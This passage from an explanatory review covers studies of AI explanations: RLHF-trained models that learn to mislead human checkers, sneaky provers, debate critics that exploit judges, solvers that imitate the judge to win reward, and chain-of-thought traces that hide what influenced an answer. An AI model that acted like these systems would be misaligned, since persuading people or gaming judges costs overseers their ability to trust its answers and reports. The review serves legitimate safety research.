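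These people did not supply the training scores. One reading model learned from a reward model that imitated earlier human judgements of arguments about such passages. Another learned from a reward model based on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' replies. A program scored 1 if it passed the two easiest tests for the problem and 0 otherwise. The researchers chose this rule because people in a pilot study had written only two or three simple tests per program.

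| Task and source of the training score | Wrong answers that people approved, before and after | Human judgements that were wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

To keep the comparison fair, Wen and colleagues counted only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Approval of these wrong answers rose by 24.1 points in the first row and 18.3 in the last. Approval of all answers rose by between 6 and 14 points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. In the first row, people ended up making more mistakes than they would have by tossing a coin.

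Readers used the full three minutes in both conditions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so neither group was trying less hard.

Training made the models better at appearing correct. Before training, the reading model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, and readers noticed. Afterwards, its arguments were consistent, and any evidence it invented was more relevant. In one case, it supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up statistics, and a reader cited them as a reason to agree. The trained programming model wrote code with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so people stopped trying to follow it and relied on their tests. One of its programs passed every test the person wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program for the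 same problem failed the person's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether the answer was actually correct. Those models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that errors in the score, rather than training itself, caused the problem.

### What the models could not see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined this study's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found what they consider major bugs. In the reading task, the reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage. It could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was right.

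During training, the model saw only the beginning of each passage, about 480 tokens (words or parts of words) out of an average of roughly 5,000. The critics had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages, and it judged that between 86% and 89% of the shortened ones contained too little information to answer the question, so the model could usually only guess. When the critics repeated the original training, the model learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

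The programming task had milder problems. Roughly a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and the model could write only 384 tokens. A tight limit may reward dense code, which could partly explain why people found the programs hard to read.

The critics then corrected one of the three experiments, the reading task with scores based on Chatbot Arena. They gave both models the full passage, which required switching from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1, and they had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose during training from about 50% to just over 70%, while the original model's had stayed near 50%. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its score rose. The original pattern therefore depended on the model or instructions as well as on the missing text.

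The published critique calls this evidence partial. The critics did not repeat the part with human judges, so nobody knows the most important number, which is how often people would approve the wrong answers that the corrected model still gives. A model that is right 70% of the time may give more persuasive explanations for its remaining errors than it did before. Its users would then have a better prior and a worse likelihood ratio, as in the third row of the table on selection.

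The original team replied that flawed scoring was part of the design. They argued that people with little time can't check a long passage either, and that many developers without large budgets shorten their texts. They also said they had never instructed a model to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so. The comparison with people is only partly convincing, because the people in their study had the passage and three minutes to search it, while the reward model had no passage to search. The team accepted that the line between unintended and intended deception is debatable.

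Both sides agree that training on approval gives a model an incentive to mislead. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained models on simulated user feedback, and argue that such training encourages manipulation of the users most vulnerable to it.

The critique also doesn't undermine the human judgements. People did approve many more wrong answers after this training, even though they had the evidence at hand. But the experiment no longer shows that ordinary training has this effect. It shows only that the effect occurs when neither the model nor the scorer can find out the truth, so the model can learn only to persuade. The model's answer was then little more than a fixed guess, as in the example where it could only choose among explanations. How far this result applies to a commercial chatbot depends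 on how often its developers reward answers that nobody involved could check, which is likely to be more common for open-ended research than for school mathematics.

### Training a model to be checkable

Scoring answers by correctness instead of by how convincing they are can create a different problem, by making the explanations harder to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics and rewarded only correct final answers. The model became highly accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and ended up almost unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to check a solution became slower and less accurate.

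The researchers wanted to preserve legibility, which is how easily a judge can check the steps of an explanation. Their method is a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. In the main experiment, the verifier had a thousandth of the prover's computing power in its initial training. Each round has two stages:

1. The researchers train the verifier on a mixture of correct and incorrect solutions, so that it learns to give correct ones higher scores.
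2. They train the prover against this verifier. Half the time they tell it to be helpful, and half the time to be sneaky. The helpful prover earns a reward for a solution that is correct and convinces the verifier. The sneaky prover earns one for a solution that is wrong and convinces the verifier.

The new solutions, including the sneaky ones, go into the verifier's training data for the next round. Both models then restart from their original state, so the verifier improves only because its training data contains better deceptions.

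The prover's reward depends first on whether its solution is convincing. If the verifier gives the solution a below-average score for that problem, the prover gets −1 whether or not the solution is correct. If the score is above average, the prover gains the difference when it has done its assigned job and loses the difference when it has not. Kirchner and colleagues also tried putting correctness first, but the two provers then developed different styles, and the verifier could apparently tell them apart by style without learning to find mistakes.

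The sneaky prover's errors became much subtler in later rounds. In one early problem, a student takes three exams in three hours. The first lasts 45 minutes and the second twice as long, so the third lasts 45 minutes. The sneaky solution added 45 and 90 to get 110, converted three hours to 150 minutes, and subtracted 110 from 150 to get 33. In a problem from a later round, two flatmates split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet. Each gallon of paint costs $50 and covers 400 square feet, so they need three gallons and should pay $75 each. The sneaky solution's only error was dividing 1,150 by 400 to get 3.25 instead of 2.875, which led it to round up to four gallons and charge them $100 each.

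The verifier became harder to fool with each round, as new sneaky provers generally needed more training to find a weakness. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's computing power, these provers found no weakness after the first round in the time the researchers allowed. But a verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power led to nonsense, and one as large as the prover did not become more robust.

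### What happened to human checkers

The researchers then tested whether solutions that a small model can check are also easier for people to check. Seventy-five people made almost 16,000 judgements. They had 45 seconds for each solution, and half the solutions were correct. They judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately when the solutions came from later rounds of the game.

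OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reported that training with such a game made text easier for humans to evaluate, which is true in comparison with earlier rounds and with training for correctness alone. The final round's solutions were more accurate than those of the starting model, which had learned from mathematics written by humans, and about as easy for people to check.

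People also became worse at catching the sneaky prover, but this result comes from a weaker pilot study. Ten people saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected their accuracy. If the result holds, the game trained one model both to write solutions that are easier to check and to mislead people more effectively. A reader could benefit from the easier checking only if she knew that the developer had switched off the sneaky role.

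Kirchner and colleagues ran another version in which the prover had no assigned role and was rewarded only for convincing the verifier. In each round, they continued training until fewer than 20% of the prover's answers were correct. The verifier learned from these failures and often became harder to exploit, but human checkers did no better from round to round. This evidence is also weak because it comes from the same pilot.

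The problems were also easy enough that most adults could solve them with a few more minutes, so the time limit had to stand in for the difficulty of a question beyond the judge. A person who can't do the mathematics at all may gain much less from a tidy solution. The method also requires problems with known answers, because researchers can't reward the sneaky prover without knowing which solutions are wrong.

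### The legibility tax and a separate translator

The helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only for correctness. Researchers call this loss the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026) put it at about 20 percentage points (60% against 80%) in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. Part of the reason may be that the prover had to work out its answer in the same text that had to be easy to check. A model may do better if it can ramble and try several methods as it works. Kirchner and colleagues suspected this and suggested training a second model to turn the rough working into a readable solution.

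Kim and Lee first trained a solver for correctness alone. They then had a translator rewrite each solution, and rewarded it for keeping the solver's answer while convincing a small verifier. A "sneaky" translator had the task of getting the verifier to accept wrong answers, and was given the correct answer to each problem so that it could avoid it.

| Model | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
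| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The tax nearly disappeared, because the translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. But the comparison may overstate the new method's advantage. Kim and Lee point out that their version of the ordinary game did not let the prover reason before writing its solution, which could explain much of its low score. The models were small and old, and no people checked the solutions. The translations became shorter and more structured over two rounds, but it is unknown whether readers would find more mistakes in them.

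Using a translator also means that the reader sees a post-hoc explanation written by a different model from the solver. Kim and Lee call a translator "faithful" if it keeps the solver's answer, which is a much weaker condition than reporting how the solver reached it. When the solver is wrong, the translator's job is to make the wrong answer convincing, and their proof treats the translation as another attempt to trick the verifier. Only the verifier then protects the reader. If it is good, the translation of a wrong answer should fail to convince it, and a developer could withhold the answer or show a warning.

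### Training with an opponent

Developers have no answer key for most of what they want a model to do, such as summarising a long document or doing open-ended research. They increasingly have another AI model score the results, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. The judge is often weaker than the model it scores, so it makes more errors that the model can exploit.

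In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether an opponent helps (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*). They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the simpler version, the model wrote a solution, the judge voted eight times on whether its answer was correct, and the reward was the share of favourable votes. In the debate version, a second copy of the model criticised the solution before the judge voted. If six of the eight votes went to the solver, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results, except in a third version, which used them to set the reward and show how well the model could do with perfect scoring.

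| What determined the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems | With further training |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell |
| AI judge after a critique | 74.7% | Accuracy held up |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers. The gain is only two points, and Kenton and colleagues consider the last column more important. A developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy has peaked, so a method whose accuracy then declines will often leave them with a worse model.

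With the judge alone, accuracy rose at first and then fell while the reward kept growing, as in the table on selection. The solver learned to add comments that imitated the judge or a critic, and less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. Its solutions also included unexplained shortcuts and claims that problems were flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In the debate version, the solver still took shortcuts but did not imitate the judge or a critic, and the judge's verdicts tracked correctness for much longer.

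Two simpler remedies failed. In one, the solver had to write numbered steps of limited length, which should have been easier to check one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower than with the judge alone and then fell further, so a layout that looks easy to check evidently doesn't make a judge check it. In the other, the judge chose the better of two solutions, much as people do when they supply preferences for a reward model. The solver learned to exploit this even faster.

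### The critic also learns to persuade

The critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. Because it received more reward when the judge rejected a solution, it later almost never conceded that one was correct. It pointed out steps that the solver had really skipped, but it also quibbled about the wording of problems. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that it used capital letters and insisted that solutions contained catastrophic flaws.

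The method worked only because the researchers limited each critique to between 50 and 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote at length and won almost every time, and accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think a debater will exploit the judge unless the rules restrain it. But a short limit may also keep the critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton are not very worried about a critic that lies, because developers would discard it after training and keep only the solver. They want the solver to have faced the harshest possible opponent. This makes sense if the goal is a more accurate solver, but the judge gave steadier verdicts after reading a critique, and a person who reads the solver's explanation gets no critique. The experiment shows that debate training can improve the prior. Because no people took part, it doesn't show whether someone whom the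 solver convinces has better evidence than before.

The researchers also weakened the judge by taking away its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The judge then needed a third turn, in which the solver answered the critic, to keep its verdicts reasonably accurate. With this extra turn, the solver became nearly as accurate as it did under the normal judge with a single critique. But the debates got worse, with the critic inventing quotations and the solver replying with capital letters and accusations.

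The two-point gain is less certain than the paper's statistics suggest. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.9% probability that debate reaches the higher peak, based on three training runs with the judge alone and four with debate. They acknowledge that this figure is too high, because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The tests covered only mathematics and scored only final answers, so a solution with bad reasoning got full marks if its answer happened to be right.

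Other attempts at debate training have had mixed results. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael reported that training debaters made a judge more accurate on reading questions, which earlier attempts had failed to show. Wells and colleagues (2026) trained a solver and a critic on easier mathematics problems. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver became more accurate, but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with baseless objections. Both can happen because the solver still gains by being correct as long as correct solutions survive the critic's objections more often than wrong ones. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained models on the prover-estimator game that Brown-Cohen and colleagues had analysed mathematically. They report problems with the incentives even though they carefully matched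 the rewards to the theory.

In a further test, Kenton and colleagues trained only the critic, using the correct answers. It learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too erratic to learn from, or that its initial verdict was too hard to change. Either way, the critic could recognise many wrong solutions but had great difficulty learning to explain them in a way that this judge would accept.

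## Tests of whether an explanation reports how the answer was reached

Training changes what a model writes, but the text may not describe how the model reached its answer. Researchers usually call a reasoning trace a chain of thought, and *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) gives medical diagnosis as an example. A model could rely on a spurious correlation in its training data, then justify its recommendation with sensible clinical reasons. A doctor who checked those reasons would learn little about why the model made the recommendation, and the correlation might not hold for the next patient.

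The paper's requirements for a faithful explanation include completeness and soundness. An explanation can therefore fail by leaving out an important cause or by giving a false one.

An explanation can be a valid proof even if it is unfaithful. For example, a system might draw a correct path through a maze after finding its answer some other way. A faithful explanation can also report bad reasoning, as GPT-5.6 Sol's argument about the exploding shell may do. Faithfulness matters when a judge can't check every step and takes good reasoning as a sign that the system knows the answer.

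### A sum done one way and explained another

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, adds 36 and 59 without writing out the steps. They built a second model that imitates the first using 30 million components, many of which respond to a recognisable idea, such as a number ending in 9. They then traced how these components influenced one another.

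The researchers found two calculations running in parallel. One estimates the size of the answer by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gives a number near 92. The other finds the last digit, which is 5 because one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it said that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. These steps do give 95, but they aren't the method the researchers had found it using. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to calculate them without such examples and so developed its own method.

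The researchers tested their account by changing the model's internal activity. The component for adding 6 and 9 was also active when the model predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. That year is 1995, which is 36 years after 1959. When they replaced this component with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998.

Some of the same model's other explanations were more faithful, and some were much less so. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the researchers found that the model computed the square root of 64, as it had written in its steps. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, the model claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no evidence of one. If the user suggested an answer to such a problem, the model sometimes worked backwards and chose steps that led to it. When the suggestion changed, the steps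 changed to match. A judge who found these steps convincing would learn nothing about whether the suggestion was correct, because the model would have supported a different suggestion in the same way.

This method can't yet check most explanations. Lindsey and colleagues say that it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those successes. The method also captures only part of what the model does, so a calculation may have taken place even if they didn't find it. Anthropic says that analyzing a prompt of only tens of words takes a person a few hours.

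### Planting a hint

An easier test is to add a hint to the question and check whether the explanation mentions it. One common hint is a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If a model usually answers B without the remark and A with it, the remark probably changed the answer, even if the explanation doesn't mention it. Miles Turpin and colleagues used this test in 2023 and found that models often followed a hint but gave other reasons for their answers.

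In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether reasoning models, which write a long trace before they answer, mention the hints they use. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that they acknowledged some types of hint as rarely as 25% of the time, while Jia and Mu's *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) gives a figure of less than 20%. By either account, the models often used a hint without mentioning it.

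Reasoning models may still do better than ordinary models. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* reports that the reasoning model QwQ 32B scored 81.7% with the Stanford professor hint, while the ordinary model Qwen 2.5 72B scored 43.9%.

*Lie to Me* (2026) reports how often open models, whose full traces researchers can read, acknowledged hints. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B did so 84.9% of the time and OLMo-3-7B-Think 56.9% of the time, although OLMo's traces were typically four times as long. A keyword search found that GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its traces but in none of its final answers.

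All these rates depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. A model may repeat the professor's opinion in passing without saying that it affected the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* cites a companion study in which the choice of classifier alone changed the measured rate by up to 30 percentage points. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that some of the apparent unfaithfulness is only incompleteness. The professor's opinion might lead the model to choose an answer that it also had real reasons to give, and a trace that reports only those reasons is incomplete but not invented.

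Even so, it may be impossible to spot a hint's influence by looking for mistakes. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that hidden information can nudge a model's choices throughout its reasoning. Suppose an estimate of a project's cost requires ten judgement calls, and a hint pushes each of them slightly upwards. Each judgement would be defensible, but the total could be much too high.

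### Cutting or altering the trace

Researchers can also test whether the written text affects the answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Tamera Lanham and colleagues did this by cutting off the model's written reasoning after each sentence and having it answer immediately. If the model already gives its final answer after three sentences out of ten, the other seven did not change it. They warn that this is not a complete test of faithfulness. A justification written after the model has settled on an answer may still describe its reasons correctly, and text that comes before the answer may not have affected it.

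According to *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, Lanham and colleagues found that a model with 13 billion parameters depended on its trace more than smaller and larger models did. As that title suggests, a low score on this test may only mean that the model can find the answer without the trace.

Newer reasoning models also write a lot after they have settled on an answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that models typically move from unstable guesses to a stable, confident answer well before the reasoning trace ends, often in a single step. Stopping the models there shortened traces by up to 55% and hardly affected performance. The remaining steps did not affect how likely the model was to give its answer, though a reader may take them for further checks.

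Jia and Mu altered traces instead of only cutting them. They took traces that had led to correct answers, changed one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. In a mathematics problem they might change a 3 to a 7, and in a multiple-choice question they might insert a confident statement that a wrong option was right. The table shows the results for Gemma 2, a small Google model.

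| Questions | Model's usual accuracy | Wrong answers after a step was altered |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Knowledge of 29 subjects | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Harder reasoning problems | 57.9% | 40.9% |

Altering a step had more effect when the model found the questions harder. Jia and Mu conclude that task difficulty explains nearly all the variation and the kind of alteration very little. But their figures suggest that the kind of alteration can matter a lot. In the multistep arithmetic problems from the hardest set, changed numbers led to wrong answers 64.5% of the time. Misleading statements did so only about 19% to 24% of the time in these problems and two similar types.

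A correct answer after an altered step is also hard to interpret. The model may never have needed the text, or it may have detected the error and silently corrected it. Jia and Mu had another AI model judge whether the original model had ignored or corrected the error in each of these continuations. Depending on its instructions, the judging model classified from 4% to 89% of them as ignoring the error. The test is therefore better at showing that a text affected the answer than that it didn't.

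In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) looked for the steps that matter most without altering any of them. They restarted the model 50 times from each point in a trace and counted how often it reached the trace's final answer. In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, but this didn't change how often it reached that answer. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. This step led it to find a wrong sign and raised its chance of reaching the answer, which was correct, from about 52% to 94%.

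Du and colleagues found that AI judges were poor at picking out the steps that mattered. Training a judge for this task helped considerably with traces that ended in a wrong answer but much less with those that ended in a correct one. However, their measure counts a step as unimportant if the model would have written it anyway. If every restart leads to the same essential calculation, writing it down does not change the model's chances. The method therefore finds the steps that change those chances, which may not be the steps that a proof most needs.

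### Traces that make no sense

A trace can help a model without meaning what it appears to mean. *State over Tokens* (2025) compares the words of a trace to stored data that carries a calculation from one stage to the next. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) tested a similar idea by keeping only the numbers and symbols in training traces, which had little effect on performance. When the researchers replaced the numbers with special symbols that no reader could interpret, models became better at multiplying two five-digit numbers but worse on another type of problem, in which each symbol had to store larger numbers.

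In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models to find a path through a maze of 30 by 30 squares. Some models learned from correct paths alone. Others also learned to write a trace, a record of how a standard search algorithm had explored the maze, before giving the path. For a third group, the researchers shuffled the traces so that each one described a different maze from the one the model had to solve.

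| What the model learned to write | Correct paths, mazes without loops | Correct paths, mazes that may have loops |
|---|---|---|
| Path only | 10.0% | – |
| Record for the same maze, then the path | 79.9% | 56.2% |
| Record for a different maze, then the path | 83.3% | 89.1% |

The models trained on shuffled records did at least as well as those trained on correct ones, although none of their correct paths came with a valid record. Further training that rewarded correct solutions did not reliably make records more valid. On mazes that may have loops, it raised the accuracy of the model trained on correct records from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of that model's correct paths that came with a valid record fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

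Valmeekam and colleagues counted a record as valid only if every move in it was legal and it led to the path the model gave. A valid record therefore proves that the path works, even if the model would have found the path without it. A reader could rely on a record that passed the researchers' checking program, but not on one that merely looked like a careful search, because the models also wrote well-formed records of the wrong maze.

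These models were trained only on mazes. Commercial models learn from a vast amount of human writing before they learn to write traces, so the words in their traces may keep more of their ordinary meaning. Valmeekam and colleagues report largely similar results with an 8-billion-parameter language model. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) argues more generally against treating traces as a record of thought.

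A correct trace does not guarantee a correct answer either. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), researchers trained small language models on correct traces and solutions. A small Llama model gave a correct trace followed by a wrong answer in up to 52% of its responses on one set of questions, up to 95% on another, and 5.5% on a third. A judge who read only the trace might have trusted an answer that did not follow from it.

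The reasoning traces that help models most may also be the hardest for people to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained four small models to answer questions about the timing of events, using DeepSeek R1's traces, summaries of them, post-hoc explanations, or correct traces generated by an algorithm. R1's traces produced the most accurate model in three of four cases. But 100 people rated R1's traces the hardest to follow, at 3.46 out of 5, compared with 4.84 for the algorithm's traces, which improved the models' accuracy least.

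The ratings measured how clear and well supported the traces seemed, not whether they were faithful. One question was about "faithfulness", but it covered only whether the reasoning fitted the facts given. The study shows that a trace can be useful to a model without being clear to a person, but not which kind of trace best reports how a model reached its answer.

### When the model needs to write things down

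The best defence of traces is that some problems take too many steps for a model to solve without them. For each token a language model produces, information passes through a fixed series of layers. Information from a late layer can return to an early one only if the model writes something down and then reads it. According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), any sufficiently long chain of reasoning must therefore pass through the written trace at some point, though other relevant reasoning may still not appear there.

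METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) tested this defence with harder hints. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave three models mathematics problems that they had failed in all ten attempts, together with a hint. Some hints stated the answer, while others took work to decode, such as a line of code that counted the characters in a Latin phrase and added 4,002. The phrase has 54 characters, so the answer was 4,056.

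METR examined 21,272 runs in which the model could not have used the clue without writing a trace. Only three traces plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the main steps of decoding it. This standard is lenient, as METR's invented example shows. The clue is "7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. METR would count this trace as faithful because it contains the calculation, although it gives a false source for it. Under a stricter standard that required a mention of the clue, models were not reliably faithful even when the clues were complex.

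A trace can still be useful under the lenient standard. METR had OpenAI's o3 read the traces without seeing the clues and decide whether the solver had used one. It flagged 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 3.8% of those that didn't, a likelihood ratio of about 26. METR had to write a special prompt to get the solvers to use the clues reliably, which made the test somewhat artificial and may have made the solvers mention the clues more often. The solvers were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3, which are now much less capable than the best models.

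In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect of difficulty in DeepSeek R1 and GPT-OSS-120B without using hints. They interrupted the reasoning traces to make the models answer early, and trained a classifier to predict the final answer from the models' internal activity. On fairly easy knowledge questions, both methods revealed the answer long before another model could tell it from the text. Stopping early cut the text by up to 80% with little loss of accuracy. On graduate-level science questions, it cut the text by only 30%, and the text matched the models' internal progress much more closely, especially for DeepSeek R1.

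Backtracking and statements of sudden realisation appeared almost only in responses where the model's internal confidence also changed a lot. Hesitation in a trace may therefore reflect real uncertainty, which would help explain why people could learn something from muddled traces they couldn't check.

More recent evidence shows that a trace can be incomplete even when the problem is hard. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, studied diagnoses that small models could almost never get right without a trace. They removed one fact about the patient and measured how much less often the model found the correct diagnosis. If the model is right 50% of the time with the fact and 40% without it, then at least (50 − 40) ÷ 50 = 20% of the correct answers it gave with the fact depended on that fact.

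Bürger and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter model diagnosing thyroid disease. They counted only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without a trace, so it could not simply have been justifying an answer it already had. In these cases, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and a note querying whether the patient was taking the hormone thyroxine influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never gave either fact as a reason. Adding the missing fact just after the model had settled on an answer had little effect, so the fact had mostly influenced the answer earlier, while the model was writing the trace.

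These results are compatible with METR's. A model has to carry out several steps to decode a difficult clue, and those steps appear in the text. A patient's sex, however, can make one diagnosis slightly more likely at many points without requiring a separate calculation. Bürger and colleagues suspect that a trace will reliably reveal an influence only if the model needs many consecutive steps to process that particular influence. They tested models with at most 31 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

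There is little public evidence about the strongest current models, because their developers hide the full traces. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra works out elementary steps internally and writes down only the crucial ones. If later models can do more without writing, they will need to write out their reasoning for fewer problems. The elementary steps they leave out are the ones a non-specialist could most easily have checked.

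## Tests of whether a system that explains well also knows

Someone who doubts that an explanation reports how a system reached its answer can test the system directly. Researchers have tested whether models can use the concepts they explain, judge arguments, and give the same answer to a repeated or reworded question. They have also searched models' internal activity for correct answers that the models never write down.

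### Defining a concept and using it

Exams often ask students to define a concept, because people who can define it can usually apply it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this holds for language models. The researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models then had to decide whether something was an example of the concept, write an example, and edit a text so that it became an example or stopped being one.

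GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. When it had to write in that scheme, it produced words that didn't rhyme, and it seemed to recognise this when the researchers asked about them.

According to Mancoridis and colleagues, a few questions are enough to test a person's understanding of a concept because people misunderstand concepts in a small number of predictable ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will write haikus that are all wrong in the same way. The researchers call a set of questions a keystone if no person who misunderstands the concept could get all of them right. But a model may misunderstand the concept in a way no person does and still answer every keystone question correctly. They call this potemkin understanding, after the elaborate facades known as Potemkin villages.

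The models defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The table shows how often some of the models made mistakes with concepts they had defined correctly. The last column comes from a separate test, in which a model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept and later had to say whether it was an example.

| Model | Wrong when classifying | Wrong when writing an example | Wrong when editing | Disagreed with itself |
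|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 29% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% | 32% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% | 2% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% | 6.5% |
| All models tested | 27.5% | 40% | 40% | 11% |

Guessing would give 50% in the first and last columns. The paper doubles the figures in those columns so that guessing scores 1, which is why its "potemkin rate" for classification is 0.55.

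A correct definition was very weak evidence that a model could use the concept. The models wrote a valid example for about 60% of the concepts they had defined correctly. Their overall success rate would have been about 57% even if they had failed on every concept they defined wrongly, so a correct definition could raise a judge's estimate of success by at most about 3 points.

Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that the failures reflect incoherence as well as misunderstanding. This fits GPT-4o, whose answers contradicted each other almost a third of the time, but not DeepSeek R1, whose answers hardly ever did even though it made about as many mistakes as the other models. R1's understanding of these concepts seems to have been stable but partly wrong.

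A second, automated procedure covered a wider range of subjects. Whenever a model correctly answered a question from a standard exam, it had to write five related questions, answer them and then grade its own answers. One question was how two people are related if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. The model correctly answered that they are third cousins, but marked that answer incorrect when grading it. Across all models, about 31% of the grades were not what they should have been.

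The researchers call this a lower bound because a model may also approve a wrong answer without anyone noticing. But they told the models to write some slightly wrong answers on purpose, to check that the models didn't simply approve everything. A model that tried to write a wrong answer but wrote a right one would count as failing, although it may only be bad at making deliberate mistakes.

Mancoridis and colleagues answer two objections to their main test. The first is that one correct definition is too little evidence of understanding, since a teacher would also want to see the student apply the concept a few times. When the researchers also required several correct classifications, the models did only modestly better on further questions. The second objection is that people might fail the same tasks. The researchers reply with examples of mistakes that nobody who understood the concept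 would make, but this is weaker evidence than giving people the tasks and counting their errors.

A human error rate would matter because some of the tasks are open to dispute. For the psychology concepts, the researchers used 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and behavioural scientists decided which biases the posts showed. Someone who can define the sunk cost fallacy correctly might disagree with the experts about a few of the posts. The formal definition also counts any mistake as a misunderstanding, but people sometimes make mistakes with concepts they understand.

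All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and the rates may be much lower for current ones. GPT-5.6 Sol showed the same pattern with the exploding shell in 2026, but it solved most of the textbook physics problems that Ansari and colleagues gave it, so such failures are now the exception on that material.

### Arguing well and judging arguments

Someone who understands an argument should be able to say what supports it and how strong it is. De Wynter and Yuan (2026) report in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* that models can hold persuasive debates but do poorly at judging the quality of the arguments or saying whether a claim has supporting premises.

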